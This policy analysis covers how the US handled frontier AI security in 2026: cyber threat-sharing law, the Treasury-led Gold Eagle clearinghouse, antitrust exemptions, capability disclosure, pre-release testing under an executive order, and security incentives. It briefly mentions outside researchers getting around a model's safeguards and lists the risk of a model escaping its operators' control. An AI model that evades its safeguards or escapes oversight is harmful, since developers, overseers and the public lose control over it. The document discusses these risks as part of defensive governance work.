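Companies that share cyber threat information rely mainly on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for legal protection. According to *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), an analysis by the law firm K&L Gates, the act protects companies that meet its conditions from lawsuits and antitrust claims, exempts the information they share from public-records requests, and ensures that sharing it does not waive legal privilege.

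Attacks on water and wastewater systems in several states in July 2026 made the case for the law more concrete. Tatyana Bolton, who runs a coalition of industrial cybersecurity companies, argued that shared reports let the government recognise a campaign and warn other likely victims before the attackers reach them.

The law covers cyber threat indicators, such as a malicious web address or the description of a software flaw, and measures to defend against them. A report that a model has found a specific flaw in a browser would probably qualify, but it is less clear whether a report that the model can now find such flaws in most browsers would. The law does not cover a report that a model can guide a novice through making a biological virus. A developer's lawyers could therefore approve a report about a single flaw but hold back one about a capability, which may matter more.

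The law also lapsed during the autumn 2025 government shutdown and again in early 2026, as Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports. The latest extension runs to 11 December 2026. The House's version of the annual defence bill would extend the law through 2035, and 35 business associations have asked Congress to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

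A long renewal of the cyber information-sharing law is stalled in the Senate because Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, will not accept one without a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026) reported that at the start of December congressional negotiators were discussing another temporary funding bill that would last into late March. That bill could also extend the law, as the last one did.

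A sharing agreement should say what happens if the law lapses again. One fallback is the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information programme, which separately protects approved submissions from public-records requests and regulatory use.

### Gold Eagle, the Treasury-led clearinghouse

In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump directed the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, with voluntary help from AI companies and infrastructure operators. The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July and said it was already receiving reports of software flaws. CISA and the Pentagon help run it.

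According to K&L Gates, the Gold Eagle platform collects software flaws that AI tools have found, removes duplicates and ranks the rest. It sends selected reports to VINCE, a web platform run by the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. Staff at the centre, which has coordinated such disclosures since 1988, then work with the software's maker on a fix and on when to publish. A spokesman for the university's institute described the process slightly differently to Cybersecurity Dive, saying that VINCE itself takes in and sorts the large volume of reports.

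A government channel for vulnerability reports could prevent a lot of wasted work. If five companies use similar models to look for flaws in the same free software library, its volunteer maintainer may receive five reports of the same flaw. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has long worked on vulnerability disclosure, says that checking reports, merging duplicates and sending fixes to everyone affected would have real value if the government did it well. Dan Lorenc, head of the software security company Chainguard, says the government has an important role in telling people about a flaw and what they can do about it.

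Both also see serious problems. Moussouris says the CERT Coordination Center cannot afford enough analysts, so reports could sit for weeks or months. Lorenc expects most people to keep reporting flaws directly to the software's maintainers. A central store of unrepaired flaws would also be an excellent target for a foreign intelligence service. The clearinghouse could reduce that risk by leaving the full technical details with the maintainer until a fix is ready, but its analysts could then check fewer reports themselves.

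Treasury's leadership is also contentious. Moussouris points out that researchers and software makers have spent decades building trust with the CERT Coordination Center and CISA, and have no such relationship with Treasury. The administration did have a reason to choose Treasury, since large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos.

Banks have a different concern, which is that their scan results could reach regulators. Treasury had promised them that the results would stay private and away from regulators, but Gold Eagle exists partly to share findings across government, according to American Banker's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the main bank regulators, is part of Treasury. A written rule barring supervisors from seeing or using Gold Eagle submissions would help more than another general assurance.

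Some of the sceptics have interests of their own. Lorenc's company runs Athena, one of several private projects that coordinate the response to flaws, and Stamos also works for a security company. Their criticisms still deserve attention, especially the one about staffing. The government could answer it by publishing the number of analysts and the average wait.

The legal protections are uncertain too. Industry associations told House leaders in July that Gold Eagle depends on the protections in the 2015 law. K&L Gates warns that a company should not assume a report sent through a university's platform counts as sharing with the federal government. Independent researchers have less protection. The Justice Department's policy is not to prosecute good-faith security research, but a later administration can change it, and it does not prevent private lawsuits or state prosecutions.

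Gold Eagle is mainly for flaws in particular pieces of software. Its reports are useful clues to what a model can do, but it was not designed to receive warnings about the model itself.

### Letting rivals talk to each other

Suppose two developers discover that their next models can help design a dangerous pathogen, and agree to hold both back for three months while they improve the safeguards. The agreement might be good for the country, but it is also an agreement between competitors to keep products off the market.

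In June 2026 Representative Bob Latta of Ohio proposed an antitrust exemption as part of the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026) would let companies exchange information or help in good faith to deal with certain AI security risks. They could also jointly delay or limit the training, testing or release of a model, but only after giving the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission written notice of the risk and the planned restriction. Those notices would be exempt from public-records requests.

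The amendment defines the risks by what an AI system might do, such as help somebody build a biological or cyber weapon, disrupt critical infrastructure or escape its operators' control. It also includes theft by certain foreign adversaries. The definition therefore covers capabilities that critical-infrastructure designation misses, and it does not depend on a developer belonging to a critical-infrastructure sector.

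The protection is narrow. If sued, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and exclusively for a security purpose. It would also lose the exemption if the Attorney General or the commission decided it had not, and either could ask a court to stop the arrangement. These conditions will make cautious lawyers nervous, but they are probably worth having, because established companies could otherwise use safety as an excuse to agree on release dates that suit them.

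The amendment also covers only antitrust law and exchanges outside the federal government. If a developer warned an agency about its own model and a customer then sued, the amendment would not protect the developer.

A separate bill on the same subject was introduced in both chambers on 23 July. The House version had five Republican and four Democratic cosponsors, according to the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026). Congress had not finished the defence bill by early December, so developers could not yet rely on Latta's exemption.

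### Reporting a capability, step by step

Security researchers have long used coordinated disclosure for software flaws. The person who finds a flaw privately tells the software's maker or a coordinator, and the public hears about it later, ideally once a fix exists. A 2024 proposal would apply a similar process to dual-use AI capabilities, to give defenders as much time as possible before a capability becomes public.

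It defines three roles. Finders discover a capability, a coordinator receives and sorts the reports, and defenders act on them. For example, suppose a developer's staff are testing an unreleased model and it writes working attacks on the controllers that run pumps at water plants.

1. The finder records the evidence. Here the finders are the developer's own testers, but they could equally be outside researchers or government evaluators. They write down the model version, the harness, the cost and how often the attempts failed. The attack code stays on a secure machine.
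2. The finder reports to the coordinator, either voluntarily or because a law requires it. The developer can still call CISA or the controller's manufacturer directly, since the coordinator is meant to be a minimum and not the only route.
3. The coordinator decides how urgent the report is. It might ask a second team to repeat the test, and check whether another developer has reported something similar. A shared scale would help here, like the one that CISA and the CERT Coordination Center already use to rank software flaws.
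4. The coordinator passes the report to a working group of agencies with a named leader. For the pump controllers, that group would include CISA and the Environmental Protection Agency, which leads the water sector.
5. The defenders act. The manufacturer repairs the controllers, perhaps with the model's help, and CISA tells utilities how to disconnect any that they cannot repair quickly. The developer restricts the capability or delays the release. Companies that rent out computing power can tighten their own security and watch for misuse.
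6. The developer and the agencies agree on what to publish and when.

Disclosing a capability differs from disclosing a flaw because one repair will not end the danger. The same model may be able to attack the next type of controller. Rivals may also reach the same capability within months, so the disclosure timetable should depend on how soon that is likely as well as on the developer's release date.

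The proposal's weakest point is the definition of a dual-use capability, which experts thought was too vague. If the definition is broad and companies fear punishment for leaving something out, they will report everything, and the coordinator may miss an important warning. A narrow definition may leave out new kinds of danger. A short list of specific tasks, which the coordinator revises every few months, would be a reasonable start.

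Parts of this system exist in the United States. Gold Eagle could handle the individual flaws in the pump controllers, and Executive Order 14409 provides for voluntary government access to some models with strong cyber capabilities before release. It is less clear where a developer should report a worrying biological result. Until the government names a coordinator for such results, each developer should at least keep an up-to-date list of officials to call in each security domain, and find out beforehand which of them have the clearance and authority to respond.

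### Whether reports lead to repairs

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the software flaws its models have found. The security firm VulnCheck reviewed it and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). On that count, about 4 per cent of these flaws had a recorded fix.

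The true share of flaws fixed may be higher. Maintainers may have repaired some without anyone updating the ledger, and they had little time to deal with the newest reports. Trivial and dangerous flaws also count equally in the total. But even if maintainers had fixed five times as many flaws as the ledger shows, almost four in five would still be open.

The people responsible for the software had already received reports of these flaws, so a faster reporting channel would not have helped much. The time and skill needed to make repairs are in short supply. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs makes this objection to Gold Eagle in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*. He says that every security team he has worked with had more repairs waiting than it could complete even before AI began adding to the backlog.

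A clearinghouse can help with this if it does more than forward reports. It can attach a tested patch, pay maintainers of important free software for their time, and tell them which flaws to fix first. *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, an analysis from the law firm Wiley, reports that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called in August for "ruthless prioritization", which would mean leaving many real but minor flaws alone for now. Operators then have to install the patches, which can be difficult at a water plant that cannot easily shut down its pumps.

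Moussouris wants Gold Eagle to establish a baseline now, because without one nobody will know whether the effort helped. The number of reports received is a poor measure, since AI can increase it almost without limit. Better measures are the median time from a report to a working fix, the time until most utilities have installed that fix, and the number of serious flaws that attackers exploited first.

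Capability warnings are harder to score because there may be only a few each year and the right response varies. Officials could test the channel for these warnings with drills twice a year. A developer would send an invented finding without notice, and an observer would time how long it took to reach someone with the power to act, then record what that person did.

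## Arranging government access to a model before release

A warning channel works only if a developer notices a dangerous capability and decides to report it. Pre-release access, in which a developer gives the government access to a model before wider release, lets officials test for such capabilities themselves. If testers learn in March that a model due out in April can break into common hospital software, they have a few weeks to warn the software's maker and help it prepare before attackers have the model too.

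The United States has two arrangements of this kind, and both depend on the developer's consent. CAISI tests models under agreements with individual developers. Since June 2026, Executive Order 14409 has provided for a separate review of models with strong cyber capabilities, with the National Security Agency (NSA) in the central role.

### CAISI's testing agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still called the AI Safety Institute. The agreements gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. The agreements are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*),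 so a company could withhold a model without breaking the law.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026, and CAISI renegotiated its older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That number isn't enough to tell how long the testers had or whether any developer changed a model because of what they found.

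Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. A tester who asks the finished product to write an attack may get a refusal even though the model has the skill, and somebody may later find a way around the safeguard, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part.

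Less of this work has been public since then. On 11 May, Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had removed its announcement of the new agreements. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies implemented the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

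### How 90 days became 30

An early, unsigned draft of the order would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (2026). By May, the draft made the review voluntary, with a 90-day window. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reported that developers would have submitted models up to 90 days before release, while SiliconANGLE (2026) reported at least 90 days.

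President Trump postponed the signing on 21 May. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the investor David Sacks had all spoken to him since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of the country's lead over China. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support for the voluntary vetting system. Musk's company xAI had signed a testing agreement with CAISI two weeks earlier, so Musk probably didn't object to testing itself.

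Senior aides then persuaded Trump that he couldn't put off a framework indefinitely, and he signed a revised order on 2 June. The University of Georgia's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports few substantive changes apart from the shorter window, so that looks like the main concession to the critics.

Thirty days is probably enough to discover that a model is dangerous in cyber operations, since Anthropic needed only about a month with Mythos Preview. But it is not enough time to repair most of the flaws such a model finds, or to run a laboratory trial like the eight-week one Hong and colleagues ran with novices. With a 90-day window, a developer that releases a new version every few months would have had a model under review for much of the year, while its foreign competitors faced no such wait.

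### What section 3 provides

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the system. They had to consult the White House and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency.

Clause (a) directs them to develop a classified benchmarking process to test models for "advanced cyber capabilities", and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides whether a model meets that threshold after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science and technology assistant, CISA's director and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials, none of whom can veto the decision. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer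 isn't guaranteed to see its own model's results.

Under the voluntary framework described in clause (b), a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". It can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

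The order counts the window back from the model's release to trusted partners, which may come weeks before public release. Press accounts often describe the window as 30 days before public release. Any access is subject to protections for confidentiality and intellectual property and against insider threats, but the order leaves the details to the framework.

Critical-infrastructure status becomes useful again when choosing partners. Section 2 of the order separately directs CISA to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. A sector agency could help find the operators that would benefit most.

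Clause (c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. But section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, so the Commerce Department can still try to restrict a model through export controls. Section 5 also gives no one an enforceable right under the order, so a developer couldn't sue merely because officials had ignored its terms.

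### One model's timetable

Suppose a developer has nearly finished a model that is much better than its last one at finding software flaws. It wants to give the model to selected security companies on day 31 and to the public on day 61. These dates are invented, because the order sets only the 30-day maximum.

| Day | What happens | What the order settles |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days before access | The developer asks whether its model is covered | The developer may ask, but officials have no deadline for answering |
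| 4 days before access | After tests on an early version, the NSA's director decides that it is covered | The director decides, using a classified threshold |
| Day 1 | Government testers get access | Access is voluntary, and the order doesn't say whether safeguards should be off |
| Day 10 | Testers produce a working attack on hospital software | Officials share the assessment with the developer as appropriate |
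| Day 15 | The developer and officials discuss which companies should get the model | They choose together, with no criteria and no procedure for disagreements |
| Day 28 | Officials ask for two more weeks | The order neither provides for an extension nor forbids the developer to agree |
| Day 31 | Trusted partners get the model | The 30 days are over |
| Day 61 | The public gets the model | The order requires no further review |

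If officials haven't answered the developer's question by day 1, the developer has to offer access anyway, delay the whole schedule, or go ahead without a review. The law firm Skadden suggests in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) that developers consider whether their release timelines should allow for the 30 days. Developers would be wise to allow time for the initial answer as well.

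The request on day 28 is harder to handle. Officials might need the extra time because hospitals have not yet installed a repair, or because the testers started late. The developer can refuse, and nothing in section 3 lets the government stop the release. But refusing would be uncomfortable after what happened to Anthropic in June.

Further training between day 31 and day 61 might also add a capability that the testers never saw, so a good access agreement would require the developer to report any substantial change and offer another round of testing.

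### What the order leaves open

The threshold for a covered model is classified, so developers cannot look it up. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), the AI policy consultant Michelle De Mooy argues that a company should be able to predict before the end of training whether its model will face review. One option is a public screening threshold based on the amount of computing used in training. An earlier federal threshold was 10^26 operations, and the European Union uses 10^25. De Mooy acknowledges that such a number is a poor measure of danger, since cheap additional training can change what a model can do. Most developers could still use it to determine whether they should contact the government.

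The order has no criteria for trusted partners either. By early August roughly 100 organisations had permission to use restricted models, according to De Mooy, and nobody had published the reasons for choosing them. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use its role in these choices against companies in conflict with the administration, Tom's Hardware reported. His concern is reasonable, because Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon. A small utility also cannot find out whether it might qualify.

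De Mooy would add a firm end date. If the government hadn't finished testing by then, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power and explained why. This is a good rule, but the days should count only while testers have a working model and the developer's help. Otherwise a developer could use up the time by providing poor access.

The order's benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could guide someone through making a virus might fall below the threshold and never count as covered. CAISI can still test for biological risks, but only under its voluntary agreements.

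A model that a company keeps for its own staff may also escape review, because the 30 days come before a planned release and such a model may never have one. The developer can ask about any model under development, but nothing in the order prompts it to.

Congress also has practical questions to ask about resources and security. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing funds and does not make clear what resources the technical work will have. It also warns that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. The NSA is better equipped than most agencies to protect these details, but the order involves several other agencies.

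### The framework and its use so far

The government began intervening in releases before it had a framework for doing so. In late June, it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let officials approve access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) reported that OpenAI agreed to a government preview. OpenAI released the model widely on 9 July. Later that month, Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

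The White House said on 3 August that the framework was complete and had met the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish it and that only participating companies would see the details.

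People familiar with the plan told Politico that the vetting would cover only top-tier products from US developers, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra, the first of its models that it rated critical for cyber capability. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the review "productive", but neither he nor the government has described what the testers found.

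The administration has also tried to get access to new models before the UK's AI Security Institute, which normally tests major models before release. In September, the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until US agencies had tested them, according to a Politico report summarised in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A senior official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. The request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, saying only US organisations had access, though the institute did test GPT-6 Astra before release.

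US officials understandably want to test a model first, so that they can protect their own systems before sharing something that could attack them. But if British testers get the model only after its release, the two governments lose an independent check when it would be most useful. If both governments tested at the same time and agreed to keep the findings secret for a few weeks, the US would keep most of its head start.

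### Whether the secrecy is justified

Some of the secrecy is clearly justified. Semafor's columnist argues that the review's real purpose is to give the government early knowledge of what is coming, for both offensive and defensive cyber operations, and that officials would want to keep this private anyway. Foreign intelligence services would also learn from a published benchmark which attacks worry the NSA most, and its questions could end up in models' training data.

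These reasons apply to the tests and the findings, but they are much weaker for the rules about how long a review lasts, who can become a partner and how a developer can object. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. When Axios asked about this, a White House official replied that the administration does not have to broadcast everything that is unclassified, which is true but isn't a security reason.

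Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). A coalition from the left and the right wants the framework published, and open-source developers were largely left out of the preview (Stan 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). By early September, federal agencies also faced a lawsuit (Hale 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

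The most serious problem is that nobody outside can check the results. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* points out that neither the administration nor the companies have to publish them or say who took part. The order doesn't require a report to Congress either. A developer could truthfully advertise that its model had been through a government review, even if the testers had found serious problems or had hardly started.

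De Mooy proposes publishing the thresholds and keeping the methods secret, as the government has long done with export controls on encryption, where companies could look up the regulated key lengths. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because engineers know a cipher's key length from its design but can learn a model's hacking skill only by testing it. The government could instead publicly describe the kind of task a model must be able to do to be covered, such as breaking into a well-defended company network without human help, and keep the exact networks and scoring classified.

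De Mooy also proposes annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what the government decided. Publishing these figures would reveal very little, particularly when a chief executive has already told reporters that his company took part. Congress could receive the details in a classified report.

### Whether developers can really refuse

The order's text makes participation voluntary, but several lawyers and analysts doubt that this gives companies much real choice. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) suggests that participation may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks harm to its reputation and closer national security scrutiny. Conner's article goes further and calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

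Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, argues that companies can decline to hand over a model but can't decline the label, because the NSA applies it using a benchmark they can't see or contest (Breaking Defense, 2026). This is right for a model already on sale, which the NSA can test like any other customer, but the agency would normally need the developer's help to test an unreleased one. The order attaches no penalty to the label, although customers or export officials might treat a covered model differently.

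The events of June are stronger evidence of pressure. Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) reports that Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with its export-control order, and describes the voluntary framework as backed by the threat of more such orders. OpenAI got the request about GPT-5.6 less than two weeks after Anthropic shut off its models. Approving individual customers is close to what a licensing office would do, and De Mooy could find no legal basis for the process beyond government pressure and the companies' calculation that resisting would hurt them more than complying.

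But in May, before Commerce had restricted any model, OpenAI and Anthropic had supported a voluntary review with a window three times as long, so they might well have taken part without any threat. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*, Altman said that the Astra review wasn't mandatory, "but we of course did it". He could have said this whether OpenAI was willing to take part or worried about refusing. A large developer's open refusal would be a better test, but no such case is publicly known.

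For now, a large American developer with federal contracts and foreign customers can legally refuse to give the government access before release, but it would be taking a considerable risk. The government has much less influence over a foreign company that publishes its model weights for anyone to download, and apparently doesn't intend to review that company's models under the framework. Officials would have to test those models after release, when attackers can already use them.

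## Choosing incentives and penalties

Developers spend money or time when they protect model weights, report dangerous capabilities and give officials early access, and in the United States much of this work is voluntary. A government that wants them to do more of it has to reward companies that cooperate or penalise those that don't.

### Why a developer may spend too little

Suppose thieves copy a model and use it to attack hospitals. The developer loses some of its reputation and its lead over rivals, but the hospitals and their patients bear most of the harm. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) warned that externalities can make it rational for a company to invest less in cybersecurity than would be best for society.

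Disclosure has the same problem. A developer that reports a dangerous capability risks a delayed release, while most of the benefit of reporting goes to those the capability would likely harm.

Customers also can't easily see how good a company's security is, so they may not pay extra for it. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment* (2024), a Bank of Canada paper, models firms that protect both themselves and their clients, and finds that the firms invest too little in security. In the model, a regulator can correct this by setting a minimum standard or by making firms bear losses that would otherwise fall on their clients.

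Developers have their own reasons to invest in security, since their weights are extremely valuable and a theft would embarrass them. RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) notes that several have published security commitments and that many can afford to carry them out. But former employees of leading developers have described a lax approach to security, and a company that thinks its rivals are cutting corners may feel pressure to do the same.

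### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A security measure costs a developer $200 million a year. It reduces the developer's expected losses by $120 million a year and the public's by $300 million.

| Millions of dollars a year | Developer's view | Country's view |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the measure | −200 | −200 |
| Developer's losses avoided | +120 | +120 |
| Public's losses avoided | not counted | +300 |
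| Result | −80 | +220 |

The developer turns the measure down, although it would leave the country $220 million a year better off. To change that decision, the government has to close an $80 million gap, and it could do so in several ways:

- It could pay a subsidy of slightly more than $80 million a year. It doesn't have to pay the full cost or match the public benefit.
- It could charge a penalty of more than $80 million a year for going without the measure. If regulators would catch the developer only one year in four, the fine would have to exceed $320 million.
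- It could make the developer liable for at least 27 per cent of the public's losses, which would add $81 million to what the measure saves it.

Liability works less well for rare disasters. Suppose the $300 million comes from removing a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $30 billion disaster, and the developer could pay at most $5 billion before going bankrupt. Even under full liability, the measure would save the developer only another $50 million a year, so the developer would still refuse to adopt it.

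Nobody can estimate the public's losses precisely, but officials may only need to know whether the measure would save the public more than $80 million a year. Above that threshold it is worth adopting, whether the saving is $300 million or $600 million. If officials think savings of $300 million and zero are equally likely, the expected saving is $150 million and the measure is still worthwhile. If they think there is only a one-in-five chance of saving $300 million, and otherwise nothing, the expected saving falls to $60 million and the country would lose an average of $20 million a year by adopting it.

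If credible estimates run from $100 million to $1 billion, officials should act without waiting for a better study. If they run from $20 million to $300 million, a one-year subsidy is sensible because officials can let it expire if further study lowers the estimate.

Officials also need to know the developer's costs, which it has a reason to exaggerate. If it claimed the measure cost $260 million, the required subsidy would appear to be $140 million. Comparing several developers' costs would help officials detect exaggeration.

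Harm to the public justifies extra spending on security only up to a limit. *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) extends a standard investment model to include outsiders' losses, and shows that including them should raise a firm's best level of spending by at most 37 per cent of the expected outside loss. For an expected public loss of $600 million a year, the increase would be at most about $222 million. The limit depends on the model's assumptions about how quickly extra spending stops helping, so it is more useful as a check on excessive demands than as a formula.

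### What other industries' rules suggest

Mitch and colleagues looked at how other American industries have dealt with underinvestment. They reviewed literature, interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity in early 2025, and studied several security regimes. They give the number of regimes as seven but list eight.

| Regime | Main reward or sanction | What the study found |
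|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | An operator needs a federal licence | Inspectors concentrate on sites with repeated or serious incidents |
| Chemical plants | Mandatory standards, until the law lapsed in 2023 | The cybersecurity guidance went more than ten years without an update |
| Electricity grid | Penalties, since a 2005 law | Some companies had not fully followed the earlier voluntary standards |
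| Health records | Fines, prison for the worst violations, and free help with compliance | The number of investigators fell by 30 per cent while breaches rose |
| Payment cards | Certification under the industry's own rules | Some scanning tools missed known flaws, so insecure companies passed |
| Federal cloud services | The right to sell to agencies | Slow approvals led some agencies to use uncertified services |
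| Defence contractors | Eligibility for contracts | Audits in 2019 found that contractors had not consistently put required controls in place |
| Classified work | Access to contracts, with criminal charges for deliberate mishandling of secrets | A security manager found the rigid rules easy to follow |

The most useful lesson for AI is that companies' self-assessments need independent checks. The health department at first relied mainly on self-assessments. When it began auditing a sample of companies, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. The Pentagon had a similar experience with defence contractors and now requires independent assessments for many of them. A subsidy or fine based only on an AI developer's own report could fail in the same way.

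Mitch and colleagues also conclude that a regime needs capable leadership, clear requirements and a means of enforcement, and that its demands should be in proportion to each company's risk and resources. They outline four approaches for AI:

- Congress could create a new institute in the Commerce Department to inspect high-risk developers, run its own break-in tests, fine violators and suspend operations. The study rates this highest for security but also expects it to burden industry most.
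- The government could buy AI only from developers that meet security standards. This would affect only companies that want federal business.
- The industry could certify its own members and publish the names of those that pass. The standards might be weaker, because strict ones would discourage companies from joining.
- Government and industry could cooperate voluntarily, for example on threat intelligence and staff vetting. This imposes no burden and offers the least security.

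The study doesn't name a best option, because the choice depends on how dangerous policymakers think AI could become. Its ratings are informed judgements, since public data was too limited to show which existing regimes produced the best security. The interviews also included few current employees of AI developers.

The regimes in the study mostly protect something from attackers or accidents, so any incentive aimed at dual-use capabilities also has to cover testing and safeguards against misuse.

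### Legal authority for each tool

A president can use some rewards and sanctions immediately, but the strongest ones generally need an act of Congress.

| Tool | What the executive can do now | What would need Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Classified threat intelligence | Clear company staff and brief them | Wider legal protection for what companies share in return |
| Shared funding of security | Offer testing and advice within existing budgets | New money |
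| Government contracts | Put security terms in contracts and purchasing rules | Terms that conflict with existing procurement law |
| Faster permits | Speed up federal reviews | Waivers of reviews that federal law requires |
| Protection from liability | Very little | Limits on lawsuits |
| Fines | Penalise breaches of existing law | Fines for breaking new AI security duties |
| Loss of contracts | Buy elsewhere, or exclude a supplier that meets a statutory test | Broader bans |
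| Export controls | Require licences for exports | Clear authority over remote access |
| Liability | Very little, since courts mostly apply state law | A federal right to sue |
| Emergency orders | Use existing emergency laws within their limits | A general power over unsafe domestic AI |

### Rewards

Threat intelligence is a good first incentive because it costs little and some of it is available only from the government. But officials shouldn't withhold warnings to punish a company for poor security, since that company may need them most.

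The government can close the gap directly with money, but it may end up paying for security that a developer would have bought anyway. It should therefore fund measures that go beyond normal commercial practice, such as defences against foreign intelligence services. Help in kind can be cheaper, and Mitch and colleagues suggest giving developers access to the government's own penetration testers, who look for weaknesses in systems by breaking into them with permission.

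Government contracts may be a weaker reward than their total value suggests. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. At an invented profit margin of 30 per cent, $100 million of such work a year would earn a developer $30 million, well short of the $80 million gap in the example. A contract might still change the developer's decision if it helped win other customers.

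Faster permits would help only developers that are building something, and state or local authorities control many of the approvals a data centre needs. This incentive also weakens over time, because officials have little left to withhold once the data centre is running.

Protection from liability can widen the gap it is meant to close. If it removed $50 million of the $120 million in losses that the developer in the example wants to avoid, the gap would grow from $80 million to $130 million. Congress could prevent this by protecting only companies that have already adopted the measure. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is a precedent. It limits nuclear operators' liability but requires them to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident.

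### Sanctions

Fines are the most predictable sanction if the law lists in advance the violations that lead to one. A regulator can start by setting a deadline for repairs, then increase the fine for a company that ignores the deadline or hides the problem.

Liability has the advantage that officials don't have to estimate the harm beforehand, because a court can do so afterwards. But a hospital might never find out which model an attacker used, let alone prove that better security at the developer would have prevented the attack.

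Emergency laws fit these problems poorly. The Defense Production Act lets the government make a company supply something the country needs, a power ill-suited to a product that is too dangerous. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is mainly for foreign threats, and according to the Harvard Law Review, it bars controls on "informational materials", which might include an AI model and its answers.

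### Making contracts depend on a security review

In May 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group that later proposed an AI sector, urged the Trump administration to vet frontier models before public release. The review would check whether models could carry out cyberattacks or develop weapons. Developers would have to pass it to be eligible for government contracts (Godoy, 2026, *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*).

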